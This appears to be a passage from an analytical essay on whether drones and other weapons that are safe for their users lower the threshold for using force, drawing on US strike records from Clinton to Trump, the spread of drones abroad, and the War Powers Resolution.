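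In a newer experiment on weapons that choose their own targets, Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Dahlmann surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, varying the information about targeting risks and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that people in all four countries reacted to the risks in similar ways, that the type of enemy made no significant difference, and that support was highest in China. The experiment varied the danger of hitting the wrong target, so it doesn't show whether people would back more attacks if these weapons kept soldiers safe.

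### How far opinion binds leaders

A modest rise in support changes only close decisions. Suppose a president will attack only with majority support, and using drones instead of ground troops adds eight points. Drones would then change the decision only for operations that 42% to 50% of people would support with ground troops. Walsh and Schulzke note that more than 70% of Americans backed the invasion of Iraq in 2003, so George W. Bush did not need safer weapons to gain majority support.

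Leaders can also act without majority support. Elections may be years away, and a president may expect a success to change people's minds. During the worst periods of the occupation of Iraq, Bush insisted that the result would eventually prove him right. This weakens the link between the surveys and the threshold for using force, because a leader may order a strike that voters dislike or refuse one they would welcome.

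Public opinion also depends partly on what leaders say. In a survey of 3,000 American adults described in OpenGlobalRights' *No, Americans don't support airstrikes that kill civilians*, even supporters of such strikes were more likely to oppose them after learning that military leaders did. If officials agree on a strike and present it as safe and precise, the public may never hear the objections that reduce support in an experiment.

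Leaders may also misjudge the public. Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler found that many policymakers believe Americans will not tolerate casualties, although their own evidence for this was mixed. A Chinese official made the same assumption during a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996, telling the Americans, "We've watched you in Somalia, Haiti, and Bosnia, you don't have the will."

Such beliefs could make drones matter more to governments than to voters. A president who wrongly expects a dozen deaths to destroy public support may reject a commando raid that most people would have accepted. When drones become available, the same president may approve a strike on that target, although the public's willingness to support an attack hasn't changed.

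## Whether American presidents struck more often once they could do so safely

American presidents could attack distant targets without endangering their own forces well before they had armed drones. From the 1991 Gulf War onwards, the Navy could fire cruise missiles from ships and submarines hundreds of miles away, and Bill Clinton repeatedly ordered such attacks.

### Cruise missiles in the 1990s

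In June 1993 Clinton fired 23 cruise missiles at the headquarters of Iraq's intelligence service, after American investigators linked Iraq to a plot to kill former president George H. W. Bush. In September 1996 he fired 44 at Iraqi air defences after Saddam Hussein's army attacked the Kurdish city of Erbil. He could probably have sent jets instead, since American pilots were already patrolling over Iraq and more than 100 allied aircraft had bombed its air defences in January 1993. The missiles therefore seem to have replaced strikes by jets rather than added to the number of strikes. Safety was not the only reason for choosing missiles in 1996, because Saudi Arabia and Turkey would not let American aircraft attack from their bases. In December 1998, when Clinton wanted to do more damage, he sent crewed aircraft as well as missiles.

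Afghanistan was much harder to reach. In August 1998, al-Qaeda's bombs killed 224 people at two American embassies. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 6*, intelligence then suggested that Osama bin Laden and other leaders would meet at an Afghan camp, and Clinton had a small group plan the strikes in secret. On 20 August the United States fired more than 70 missiles at Afghan camps and a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. The missiles missed bin Laden, and the evidence linking the factory to chemical weapons proved weak.

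Clinton told a general that commandos jumping out of helicopters would scare al-Qaeda more than missiles would, according to *Fighting in the War Room* (Chávez and Gannon, 2023). But a congressional inquiry later concluded that the military had not supported sending troops into Afghanistan (The Washington Times, 2004). General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the inquiry that he did not think he could send them without a declaration of war on the Taliban. August 1998 is therefore a plausible case of missiles adding an attack that would not otherwise have happened, since Clinton had a strong motive to attack and no acceptable way to put Americans on the ground. Without missiles, though, he might have accepted the risks of a bombing raid after 224 deaths.

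Evidence from the following year points the other way. The 9/11 Commission's *From Threat to Threat* describes how Clinton and his aides looked for ways to have bin Laden expelled, captured or killed, and the Navy kept cruise missiles within range. Yet a chronology in the NZ Herald lists three occasions in 1999 when officials considered a strike but did not launch one. In February they feared killing an Emirati prince who might be at the same hunting camp as bin Laden. In May sources gave detailed reports of bin Laden's location in Kandahar over five nights, but the military doubted the reports' precision and worried about bystanders. In July the intelligence was too sketchy.

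Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, also worried about retaliation. He wrote of one proposed attack that if bin Laden responded, "we're blamed", according to a second Washington Times report (2004). Missile strikes in 1999 would have been as safe for Americans as those of August 1998, but Clinton had less reason to take the other risks once the embassy bombings were months in the past.

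### Kosovo

NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999 lasted 78 days, and enemy fire killed nobody on NATO's side. Crewed aircraft did most of the bombing. Pilots generally stayed above 15,000 feet, beyond the reach of many Serbian weapons. The Serbs shot down two American jets, but rescuers recovered both pilots. On the first night, Clinton told Americans that he did not intend to send troops into Kosovo to fight.

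It is hard to believe that Clinton would have gone to war in March 1999 if an invasion had been the only option, so Kosovo is a better example than the missile strikes on Iraq of safer weapons leading to an additional use of force. During the war, officials also held back a riskier weapon while they kept using a safer one against the same enemy. The Army sent 24 Apache attack helicopters to Albania, but they never flew a combat mission, largely because the Pentagon expected to lose some of them.

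Their caution weakened as the war went on. NATO leaders had expected a few days of bombing to be enough. By the middle of May Serbian forces were still driving Albanians from their homes, and Clinton said that NATO should not rule out any option. Serbia gave in before he had to decide whether to invade. A government may therefore start a war because it looks safe and later, once its reputation is also at stake, consider risks that would have kept it out at the beginning.

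### From about 50 drone strikes to more than 500

Macdonald and Schneider's *How Will Trump Wage War?* reports that George W. Bush's administration carried out about 50 drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and Barack Obama's carried out more than 500. Safety alone cannot explain this increase, because a drone strike was as safe for its crew in 2004 as in 2010, though critics often cite the increase as evidence that safe weapons lead to more force.

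The rise also began before Obama took office. The United States carried out about five drone strikes in Pakistan in 2007 and nearly 40 in 2008, Bush's last full year. The number peaked at more than 120 in 2010 and fell to three in 2016, even though drones were more capable by then.

American strikes in Yemen rose from about 40 in 2016 to more than 120 in 2017, Donald Trump's first year in office. The United States carried out about 220 strikes in Somalia during Trump's first term and about 50 during Joe Biden's presidency. The only publicly known American strike in Afghanistan between the withdrawal of August 2021 and the end of 2024 killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in July 2022.

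These totals vary by source. *Strategic Drones* (Alfano, Clarr and colleagues, 2025) lists 989 drone strikes from 2009 to 2020: 381 in Pakistan, 315 in Afghanistan, 249 in Yemen and 44 in Somalia. Macdonald and Schneider put the number in Afghanistan alone at 1,300 between 2015 and early 2017. Such gaps arise partly because the military often does not say whether a strike came from a drone or a jet, and partly because the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, whose records Alfano and colleagues use, began tracking strikes in Afghanistan only in 2015.

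Several things changed between Bush's first years and Obama's, and each would leave different traces.

| Explanation for the rise | What we would expect to see if it were right |
|---|---|
| More drones | Strikes rise when new aircraft and crews arrive, and fall when commanders move them to another war |
| Better intelligence | Commando raids and crewed strikes rise too, since they need the same information |
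| A changed threat | Strikes follow plots and attacks, whatever weapon is available |
| Troop withdrawals | Strikes rise in places that American soldiers have recently left |
| Less risk to Americans | Presidents refuse a crewed attack on a target, then approve a drone attack on it |

Several of these explanations are probably partly right. Macdonald and Schneider accept that the supply and quality of drones account for some of the increase. The threat also changed when al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit in December 2009.

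Troop withdrawals do not explain the drone strikes in Pakistan well. Strikes there peaked while Obama was sending more troops to neighbouring Afghanistan, and fell as those troops left. Many militants in Pakistan's border region were crossing into Afghanistan to fight American troops, so the number of strikes may have risen partly because more Americans were in danger nearby.

Few public cases match the last row, because records of rejected attacks usually stay secret.

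### The air war on Islamic State

The American-led air war on Islamic State, which began in August 2014, was far larger than the drone campaigns outside war zones. The coalition had conducted more than 34,000 strikes in Iraq and Syria by the end of 2019. Crewed aircraft carried out 77% of the strikes in the first nine months. Obama had relied on drones in Pakistan, but he sent pilots in large numbers once a militant group had seized much of Iraq and Syria.

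He still kept the danger to Americans low. He promised that American combat troops would not fight on the ground, and the United States relied on Iraqi and Kurdish forces instead. Islamic State had few weapons that could reach a jet. The campaign therefore shows that a president did not need drones to use force on a large scale, but it does not show that he would have accepted heavy American losses.

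Two of America's allies reacted in opposite ways to the loss of a pilot. A Jordanian jet crashed in Syria in December 2014, and Islamic State captured its pilot and burned him to death. Jordan increased its strikes. The United Arab Emirates suspended its strikes because it was concerned about rescuing pilots, and resumed them after the United States moved rescue aircraft closer.

### Killing and capture

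Critics also argue that American forces killed people they would once have tried to capture. Good Authority contrasts three capture attempts with 200 drone strikes, which might suggest the same.

But those figures cover different kinds of target. The strikes killed an estimated 1,000 people, most of whom cannot have been high-profile. Chávez and Gannon cite a count by the research organisation New America in which senior militants were only 2% of those killed in Pakistan and 6% in Yemen. Some of the others were bystanders or companions of the target, but many were ordinary fighters.

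The low share of senior militants among those killed weakens the claim that killing replaced capture, because the United States would hardly have sent commandos across Pakistan to arrest an ordinary fighter. But it strengthens the case that drones led to additional strikes, because a president would probably not have risked a soldier's life to attack these targets, as with the militia commander in the earlier example. Some may have died in attacks meant to protect troops in Afghanistan, which the United States might otherwise have carried out with artillery or a jet.

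Geography explains part of the change for senior figures. In 2002 and 2003, Pakistani police and American agents captured several al-Qaeda leaders in cities such as Karachi and Rawalpindi. One was Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 2001 attacks. Most drone strikes, however, were in the tribal areas along the Afghan border, where the police had little power. Detention had also become harder because Obama closed the CIA's secret prisons and did not want to send new prisoners to Guantánamo Bay.

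American forces could still capture people when the government wanted them enough. They seized Ahmed Warsame, a Somali militant, at sea in 2011 and questioned him on a Navy ship for two months before flying him to New York, where he pleaded guilty. In October 2013 they seized an al-Qaeda suspect outside his home in Tripoli. Obama's rules allowed a strike only when capture was not feasible. But feasibility depends partly on how many casualties a government will accept, so a government that would accept none could honestly conclude that hardly any capture was feasible.

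### Presidents who dislike risk, and presidents in trouble

Macdonald and Schneider (2017), in *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions*, asked whether a president's attitude to risk affects the choice between crewed and uncrewed weapons. They studied Bush and Obama during the war in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2013. They measured each man's attitude by classifying the verbs in his statements according to who was acting and how cooperative or hostile the action was. Bush's approach to risk changed with the situation, while Obama's stayed much the same. In a later summary, they describe Obama as averse to risk and inclined to use drones, and Bush as more willing to send pilots.

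This evidence is about a choice among weapons in a war already under way. With only two presidents, it is also hard to separate their attitudes from the times they governed in, because Obama had many more drones. Macdonald and Schneider thought that a third president, Trump, accepted more risk than Obama, citing a commando raid in Yemen in January 2017 in which a Navy SEAL died. Yet drone strikes also increased that year. A president's attitude to risk may affect the mix of weapons without determining the amount of force used.

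Chávez and Gannon examined about 250 American military operations between 1989 and 2021. They ranked the means used in each from most to least risky: ground troops, paramilitary forces, aircraft supporting troops at close range, bombing, cruise missiles and drones. They compared these rankings with the president's disapproval rating in the month before each operation, controlling for terrain, distance from American bases and differences between presidents. Presidents used higher-tech, less risky means when disapproval was higher. The result held under all three of their scoring methods and several statistical models.

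Their example is Iraq in 2011. Generals first proposed leaving 20,000 to 24,000 troops there, and the White House kept asking for fewer as Obama's re-election campaign approached. At the end of the year it left none. However, Iraq had also refused to give American soldiers immunity from its courts.

The data cover only operations that took place, so they show which means presidents used but not how often presidents chose force over its alternatives. Suppose a popular president orders 12 operations a year, six with ground troops and six from the air. An unpopular president could reach a 75% share of air operations while ordering more operations in total, fewer, or the same number.

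| What the unpopular president does | Operations with ground troops | Operations from the air | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces some ground operations with air operations | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Adds air operations | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Drops ground operations without replacing them | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The share is the same in each case, but the total amount of force stays the same, doubles or falls by a third. Chávez and Gannon's data also exclude CIA strikes, and therefore most of the campaign in Pakistan. They also found that higher American casualties were associated with riskier means, which doesn't fit well with the idea that losses push presidents towards safer weapons. They suggest that the military may have been replacing soldiers lost in operations that already relied on ground troops.

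### Drone strikes before elections

The study by Alfano and colleagues comes closer to measuring the decision whether to use force. They recorded whether the United States carried out at least one drone strike in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Somalia or Yemen in each week from 2009 to 2020. They compared the five weeks before each presidential or midterm election with the rest of the year, controlling for the season, economic conditions and terrorist attacks. Under Obama, a strike was about 35 percentage points more likely in a pre-election week. The average chance across all weeks of his presidency was 76%.

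The paper found no matching increase in crewed strikes, which are less popular with voters. If officials had only carried out later drone strikes early, the number of drone strikes would have dipped in the following months, but the paper found no dip. If these findings are right, some of the drone strikes would not otherwise have happened, and the motive for them was political.

Cloud cover provided a further test, because drone crews often cannot strike through thick cloud. According to leaked documents, American forces had 60 days to carry out a strike once the president had approved it. When the weeks before an election were cloudy, strikes became more likely in the month after the vote, as one would expect if Obama had approved unusually many strikes and the weather had delayed them. Before elections, but not at other times, unusual cloud in three of the countries also made a strike in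 the fourth more likely. This suggests that officials wanted a strike somewhere and cared less about which country it was in.

The evidence has several weaknesses. Obama's presidency included only four such elections, and he was on the ballot in just one. The main measure is whether a week had any strike, so it can rise without additional strikes. If officials spread four strikes over four weeks instead of two, the share of weeks with a strike doubles. The estimate for crewed strikes is also imprecise, compatible with anything from a fall of 30 points to a rise of 24.

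Alfano and colleagues found no clear increase before elections under Trump and conclude that the pattern was specific to Obama. But the difference between the two presidents could be due to chance. They estimated a rise of 8 points under Trump, with a standard error of 12. The standard error for Obama was 13, so the 27-point gap between the two estimates has a standard error of about 18.

Even if Obama did time strikes for elections, the safety of the crews may not have been the reason. Voters may like drones because they protect Americans, because they seem precise, or because they welcome news of a terrorist's death. Presidents were also suspected of using force for political gain before armed drones existed. Clinton ordered the missile strikes of August 1998 three days after admitting his affair with Monica Lewinsky, although his advisers denied any connection.

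### What officials said about their own decisions

For *Weird Birds* (2018), Loren DeJonge Schulman took the more direct approach of interviewing dozens of people who had advised senior officials, mostly under Obama. Schulman, who had worked on Obama's National Security Council staff and in the Pentagon, conducted the interviews for CNAS and asked each person about 20 questions.

Nearly all said that policymakers valued drones for their low cost, counting political trouble and danger to Americans and civilians as well as money. One described the reasoning as "Without drones we might not undertake this mission; with drones we can do it." This person had watched such decisions and was describing missions that might not have happened without drones, though these could include surveillance as well as strikes. Another warned that because drones were lower cost, officials had to guard against thinking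 they were "no cost".

The interviews also suggest how lower risk changes debate inside government. A mission with a pilot needs a rescue plan, so the military has to raise the possibility of failure, whereas a drone mission needs no such plan. Two respondents thought this might lead officials to pay less attention to other dangers, such as losing the aircraft or angering a partner government. Another said the absence of risk to personnel distorted the Pentagon's part in the discussion. Drones may therefore remove an occasion for someone to argue against an attack, as well as reducing the risk to personnel.

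Schulman's study is about the choice to use force at all, but it relies on respondents' memories and their guesses about what would have happened otherwise. Schulman calls it "almost impossible" to say whether policymakers would have chosen not to act if they had lacked drones. The respondents also complained constantly that there were too few drones, which supports the view that supply helped determine the number of strikes.

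### Rules that raised the threshold

Obama's officials worried enough about a lower threshold for using force that they required senior policymakers to oversee strikes, according to Schulman's second paper, *Behind The Magical Thinking* (CNAS, 2018). The rules Obama announced in May 2013 set four conditions for a strike outside a war zone. The target had to pose a continuing and imminent threat to Americans, capture had to be infeasible, and officials had to be nearly certain that they had identified the right person and that no civilians would die.

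*Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) tests the effect of the last condition in Pakistan. It compares strikes before and after July 2011 because officials told the researchers that the administration had begun applying the condition about two years before announcing it. By the middle of the available estimates, 263 earlier strikes killed 607 civilians, or 2.3 per strike, and 167 later ones killed 90, or about 0.5 per strike. The paper estimates that the stricter standard prevented about 12 civilian deaths a month.

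They found no sudden change in the number of strikes. In months with any strikes, the average fell gradually, from 5.2 before July 2011 to 3.2 afterwards. The rule may have made crews wait until bystanders had left, rather than making officials cancel the attack. If so, it would have raised the threshold for striking at a particular moment more than for striking a particular person.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Raman and colleagues chose July 2011 partly by searching the same casualty data for a break in the trend, which makes it easier to find a sharp fall at that date. Relations with Pakistan also changed that year, after a March strike that reportedly killed many civilians and the May raid on bin Laden.

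Later presidents changed the rules while the technology stayed much the same. Alfano and colleagues note that in March 2017 Trump declared Somalia and parts of Yemen areas of active hostilities, so strikes there no longer needed individual White House approval. This change could explain why strikes increased in both countries. But Trump also wanted a more aggressive campaign, so the new rules may have been a means of increasing strikes rather than an independent cause.

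When Biden took office in January 2021, he again required White House approval for strikes outside war zones, and the United States carried out none in Somalia for six months. But Trump had just withdrawn most of the roughly 700 American troops there, which left fewer Americans to defend and fewer sources of intelligence. Biden sent several hundred troops back in 2022, yet strikes remained far less frequent than under Trump. That makes it more likely that policy, and not just the absence of troops, had kept the number down.

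C4ISRNET's *What can the White House learn from how Obama managed drones* (2018) quotes Schulman's finding that many officials were "moderately satisfied" that their procedures had limited the risk of a lower threshold for using force. Schulman objected that they had replaced congressional and public debate with secret oversight by officials who would soon leave. In early 2025 Trump's second administration relaxed the rules again, and American forces carried out more than 100 strikes in Somalia that year.

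## What happened as armed drones spread to other countries

Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Horowitz and colleagues count another 18 countries that obtained them between 2011 and 2019. If weapons that are safer for the country using them lower its threshold for using force, these 18 countries should also have become more willing to use force after obtaining armed drones.

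### How far drones have spread

In *Who's prone to drone?* (2022), Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann studied which countries sought and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. States were more likely to pursue drones if they faced threats such as terrorism or wanted more international prestige. Non-democracies became more likely to obtain them from 2011, when China entered the market. Agreements on missile technology limited American exports but did not bind China.

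Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict* reports that the number of states using drones rose from 16 in 2018 to 40 in 2023. Over the same period, the number of non-state groups that carried out a drone attack rose from 6 to 91, and recorded strikes rose from 421 to 4,957. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index Briefing 2026*, the number of states with a recorded strike more than tripled between 2018 and 2025, and the number of attacks rose about 115-fold.

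These figures are rough. Much of the data comes from ACLED, which monitors political violence and counts places hit per day, so several strikes on one town in a day can appear as a single event. The records also seem to miss many deaths at the front. Vision of Humanity attributes fewer than 400 deaths in Ukraine to drone strikes, while the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts* attributes 70% of battlefield deaths and injuries in Ukraine in 2024 to drones.

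The number of armed conflicts has not closely followed the spread of drones. Davies, Pettersson and Öberg (2022), in *Organized violence 1989–2021 and drone warfare*, counted 31 to 39 conflicts a year involving at least one state between 2000 and 2013, and 52 to 56 a year from 2015 to 2021. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports 61 for 2024. Most of the rise therefore came by 2015, when few states had armed drones. Conflicts between states rose from three in 2024 to six in 2025, according to SIPRI's *Global trends in armed conflict* (2026), but numbers this small can easily double by chance.

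Bombing can decrease even as more groups get drones. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) reports that 58 non-state groups used drones for the first time in 2025. But aerial warfare worldwide fell by 17%, as Israel and Turkey scaled back their air campaigns in Lebanon and Iraq.

### Separating the drones from the threat

Fuhrmann and Horowitz found that threatened states are more likely to seek drones, so simply comparing states with and without them is misleading. Comparisons of rebel groups have the same problem. *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, a study of 998 armed groups between 1995 and 2019, found that groups that attacked more intensively were more likely to pursue drones.

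A better design would compare the change in each state's use of force after it obtained drones with the change in similar states that had none. Suppose a state attacks militants abroad 4 times a year before it buys drones and 10 times a year afterwards. Over the same period, neighbours that face the same militants but have no drones go from 4 attacks a year to 7. The growing threat would then account for three of the six extra attacks, and drones might account for the other three. The count has to include raids, artillery and crewed aircraft as well as drones, because otherwise a state that only switched from those methods to drones would appear to be using force more often.

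Even this comparison fails if a government buys drones because it is already planning a war. Ideally, researchers would study states that obtained drones for reasons unrelated to any plans for war. China's entry into the market around 2011 comes close, because it suddenly made drones easier for non-democracies to buy. But the Arab uprisings began around the same time and led to wars in several non-democracies, so their effect would be hard to separate from that of Chinese exports.

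Few studies have examined whether countries used force more readily after acquiring armed drones. The closest is *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2022), which covers 18 countries with armed drones between 2001 and 2019, but it measures the terrorism a country suffered rather than the force it used. *Do armed drones reduce terrorism?* (Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) reports that obtaining drones led to 35% fewer terrorist attacks a year and 75% fewer deaths, though the numbers changed with the statistical model. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, since governments may buy drones when terrorism is at its worst.

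Of the 18 countries with armed drones, only 11 had carried out a drone strike by 2019, so owning armed drones does not by itself lead a government to use them.

Hung's master's thesis, *The Small-State Drone Advantage* (2024), tested the link between drones and conflict more directly, using crises from 2000 to 2020 between pairs of countries that included at least one small state. Hung expected drones either to deter a small state's enemies or to embolden the small state itself, but found no significant effect in either direction. After adjustment for wealth, alliances and other differences, drone possession was associated with a 0.9 percentage point higher chance of a crisis in a given year, with a standard error of 2.3 points.

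That result is too imprecise to show whether drones make crises more or less likely. About 4% of the pairs without drones had a crisis in a given year, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 3.6 percentage points to a rise of 5.4, so drones might prevent nearly all such crises or more than double them. Hung also lacked purchase dates and counted a state as having drones only once it had used them in combat. This hides any case in which owning drones without using them was enough to keep the peace.

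Without better statistics, much depends on individual cases and on whether the governments concerned would otherwise have sent troops.

### Turkey in Iraq, Syria and Libya

Turkey began using armed drones in the mid-2010s against the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which had been fighting the Turkish state since 1984. Turkey's best-known drone, the Bayraktar TB2, generally costs less or performs better than its rivals, according to International Crisis Group's *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports* (2024).

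Turkey was attacking the PKK in Iraq before it had armed drones. In 1995 it sent about 35,000 soldiers across the border, and its troops and jets returned many times. Many of its later drone strikes there probably replaced riskier operations, but drones may also have let it kill individual commanders it would not have sent soldiers after.

In Syria, Turkey used troops and drones together. It launched ground offensives in 2016, 2018 and 2019. In February 2020 an air strike in Idlib province killed more than 30 Turkish soldiers, and Turkey responded with a large drone campaign against the Syrian army. The risk to its troops had not kept Turkey out of Syria, and the deaths in Idlib led it to use more force.

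Libya is a more likely case of addition. Turkey supplied TB2s to the government in Tripoli, which was defending the capital against the rival Libyan National Army. The drones, together with better air defences and jamming equipment, helped the government push the attackers back in 2020. Turkey would have found it hard to land and supply an army across the Mediterranean. It did send some Turkish officers, along with several thousand Syrian fighters, who took on much of the danger that drones could not remove. Shaw's idea of risk transfer fits this intervention at least as well as the idea of riskless war does.

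Turkey's campaign in Iraq eased in 2025, even though its drones were better and more numerous than ever. The reason was probably political. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) describes a sustained peace process between the Turkish government and the PKK.

### Azerbaijan's war over Nagorno-Karabakh

Armenian forces won control of Nagorno-Karabakh, a mostly Armenian region inside Azerbaijan, in a war that ended in 1994. Azerbaijan attacked in September 2020, three months after announcing that it would buy TB2s. The fighting lasted six weeks and killed about 7,000 people.

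*How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) reports that Azerbaijan used its TB2 drones to destroy $1 billion worth of Armenian equipment. Azerbaijan also converted Soviet-era crop dusters into drones and flew them as bait. Armenian crews revealed their positions when they switched on their air defences against the crop dusters, and Azerbaijan could then attack them.

But Azerbaijan also sent troops, and about 2,900 of its soldiers died. For a country of 10 million people, that is like the United States losing about 95,000 soldiers in six weeks. Azerbaijan's government accepted these losses, so the idea that war had become safe does not explain why it started the war.

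Drones may still have helped cause the war. They raised Azerbaijan's chance of winning, which is the mechanism in Lyall's argument about frozen conflicts. They may also have reduced the losses its leaders expected. If, for example, the leaders thought a ground assault would kill 10,000 of their soldiers without drones and 3,000 with them, the risk to their own forces fell sharply but was still high. Azerbaijan had other reasons to attack in 2020, including strong Turkish support and years of fruitless negotiations, so it is impossible to say how much the drones contributed.

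### Foreign drones in Sudan

Sudan's civil war began in April 2023 as a power struggle between the army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF). Foreign drones have changed how the two sides fight, though they did not start the war. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos write that Iran and Egypt sent drones to the army, while the United Arab Emirates sent Chinese models to the RSF. The Emirates deny backing the RSF, according to Reuters' *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes* (2026).

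Drones accounted for more than 1,630 of the 2,230 civilian deaths in Sudan's war from January to October 2026, according to a UN count cited in allAfrica's *2,230 Civilian Deaths in Sudan in 10 Months, Most From Drone Strikes* (2026). Sudan Tribune's *Foreign support, deadly drone strikes in Sudan war* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission traced the shift to aerial warfare since 2025 to foreign drones, munitions and personnel.

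None of the suppliers seems likely to have sent a large army to Sudan instead. The Emirates sent ground troops to Yemen in 2015, lost dozens of them in a single missile attack, and withdrew most of the rest in 2019. But much of this support is more like giving a foreign ally rifles or artillery shells, which governments did long before drones existed and which did not risk their own soldiers either.

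Unlike rifles, drones give the recipient air power. A donated fighter jet needs a pilot with years of training, and if the donor lends one from its own air force, the enemy might capture that pilot. A crew can learn to operate a TB2 drone in months. Foreign drones therefore probably allowed Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF), which had no air force, to carry out many air strikes that they otherwise would not have. The Sudanese army already had crewed aircraft, so some of its drone strikes may have replaced bombing by jets.

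It is less clear whether drones increased foreign involvement overall. *Outside forces fuel Sudan war, new report finds* (Global Issues, 2026) describes networks in several countries that recruited, trained and deployed foreign fighters for the RSF. Outsiders were therefore willing to risk people as well as machines, though the deaths of hired foreigners cause little political trouble for whoever pays them.

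### Whether drones make civil wars longer

Schwartz, Chin and Bartos argue that drones worsen civil wars in three ways. Cheap drones give rebels a better chance against a government, low costs and low risks encourage foreign states to intervene, and constant surveillance makes it hard for either side to advance. Their evidence consists of examples and counts of drone use, which do not establish any of these effects without further inference.

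| Claim | What they observe | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| Drones help start civil wars | More armed groups use drones, and rebels in Syria and Myanmar build their own | Some groups would not have rebelled without drones |
| Drones encourage intervention | Foreign states supplied drones to both sides in Sudan, and Rwandan drones aided the M23 rebels in Congo | These states would otherwise have done less |
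| Drones prolong wars | Fighting in Ukraine and Sudan dragged on while both sides used drones | These wars would otherwise have ended sooner |

The first claim has the weakest support, because the Syrian and Burmese rebels were already at war when they began using drones. The article also reports drone attacks in 46 conflicts in 26 countries in 2021, but Uppsala University's *Major increase in conflict-related deaths* (2022) gives those figures for the whole period since 2001.

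The claim about intervention is closest to the argument about risk to one's own forces, and the general trend fits it. The number of civil wars in which foreign states take part has risen by more than 175% since 2010, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace. But that rise began before most states had armed drones. Rwanda is also a weak example, since UN experts estimated in 2024 that it had 3,000 to 4,000 of its own soldiers in Congo. Its drones supported an intervention that was already dangerous for its troops.

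The evidence on whether drones shorten or prolong wars is mixed. In Ethiopia, rebels from Tigray advanced to within 200 kilometres of the capital before the government drove them back with drones from several countries. The Africa Center credits that campaign with leading to the 2022 ceasefire, but Schwartz and colleagues suggest that drones "arguably" made the government less willing to negotiate. Both may be right if the government refused to talk while it was winning and then obtained the terms it wanted.

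Which sides have drones seems to matter more than whether drones are present at all. Megatrends Afrika's *The Myth of the Gamechanger* (2025), a study of Mali, Chad and Sudan, concludes that drones' effect on the balance of power depends on whether both sides have them, on the terrain and on the type of fighting. The Tigrayan rebels had no drones and little air defence, and they lost. In Sudan both sides have foreign suppliers, so each can offset the other's gains. This suggests that foreign intervention on one side may shorten a war, and that a rival intervention may then prolong it.

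### Safe weapons and cheap weapons

The organisation Insecurity Insight expects armed forces to use drones more often because they are much cheaper than piloted aircraft and carry minimal risk for their operators, according to Global Issues' *Armed Drone Attacks on Humanitarian Aid Efforts Put Future at Risk* (2025). Some drones offer only one of these advantages.

| Weapon | Approximate price | Danger to its crew |
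|---|---|---|
| Crewed fighter jet | Tens of millions of dollars | Depends on the enemy's air defences |
| Reaper drone | $30 million to $50 million | Very low |
| Shahed-136 drone | Under $100,000 | Very low |
| Small commercial drone with explosives | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | Often high, because operators work near the front |

Cheap drones let groups that could not previously afford aircraft attack from the air. A rebel group with $50,000 cannot buy a fighter jet, but it can buy 50 drones at $1,000 each. If violence then increases, the cause is the group's new capability, and its leaders may be as careful with their fighters' lives as before. This effect is separate from that of lower risk, which changes how a government chooses to use the forces it already has.

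If safety were the main cause, drone use should grow most among governments that suffer politically when their soldiers die; if price were, it should grow most among poor states and armed groups. Use has grown much faster among non-state groups than among states, which fits the price explanation better. The Guardian (2026) reports that in Colombia, where attackers mostly target police, army patrols and rival groups, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025.

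Even for guerrillas, price is only part of the explanation, because dropping a grenade on a police post from a drone is also less risky than storming it. Cheap drones may therefore lower their threshold for using force as well as widen their options. Researchers cannot separate the two effects by counting attacks. They would need to know which attacks the same groups had previously considered too dangerous.

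The war in Ukraine is the clearest example that using many drones does not necessarily keep a side's own soldiers safe. Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and said it would make up to 4 million in 2025. Yet hundreds of thousands of soldiers have been killed or wounded, and Russia has continued a war of attrition at what ACLED's *How six new trends are shaping conflict* calls "a high cost for its personnel".

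A drone reduces the danger to the person who would otherwise fly the mission, but enemy drones increase the danger to everyone else near the front. Only the first effect mattered much when the United States attacked militants who could not hit back. As more states and armed groups obtain drones, governments will have more ways to strike from a distance, but invading with ground troops will become more dangerous. Drones could therefore lower the threshold for air strikes while raising it for invasions.

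## Whether legal and political limits hold when few troops are in danger

Laws can raise the threshold for using force by making a leader ask permission first. The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. Ravert (2026), in *Emerging Technology and Presidential War Powers*, explains that the drafters changed Congress's power from "make war" to "declare war" so that presidents could respond to sudden attacks. Presidents now claim far broader power. Their lawyers say they may act alone if an operation serves an important national interest and falls short of war, which the lawyers judge partly by how much danger American troops are in.

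### The 60-day limit

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over Richard Nixon's veto, in response to the Vietnam War. It applies when a president sends American forces into "hostilities", or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, without Congress's approval. It has four main steps:

1. The president must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance".
2. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours.
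3. The president must end the operation within 60 days unless Congress authorises it. A written statement that military necessity requires more time can add 30 days.
4. At any time, both chambers can direct the president to withdraw the forces by passing a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature.

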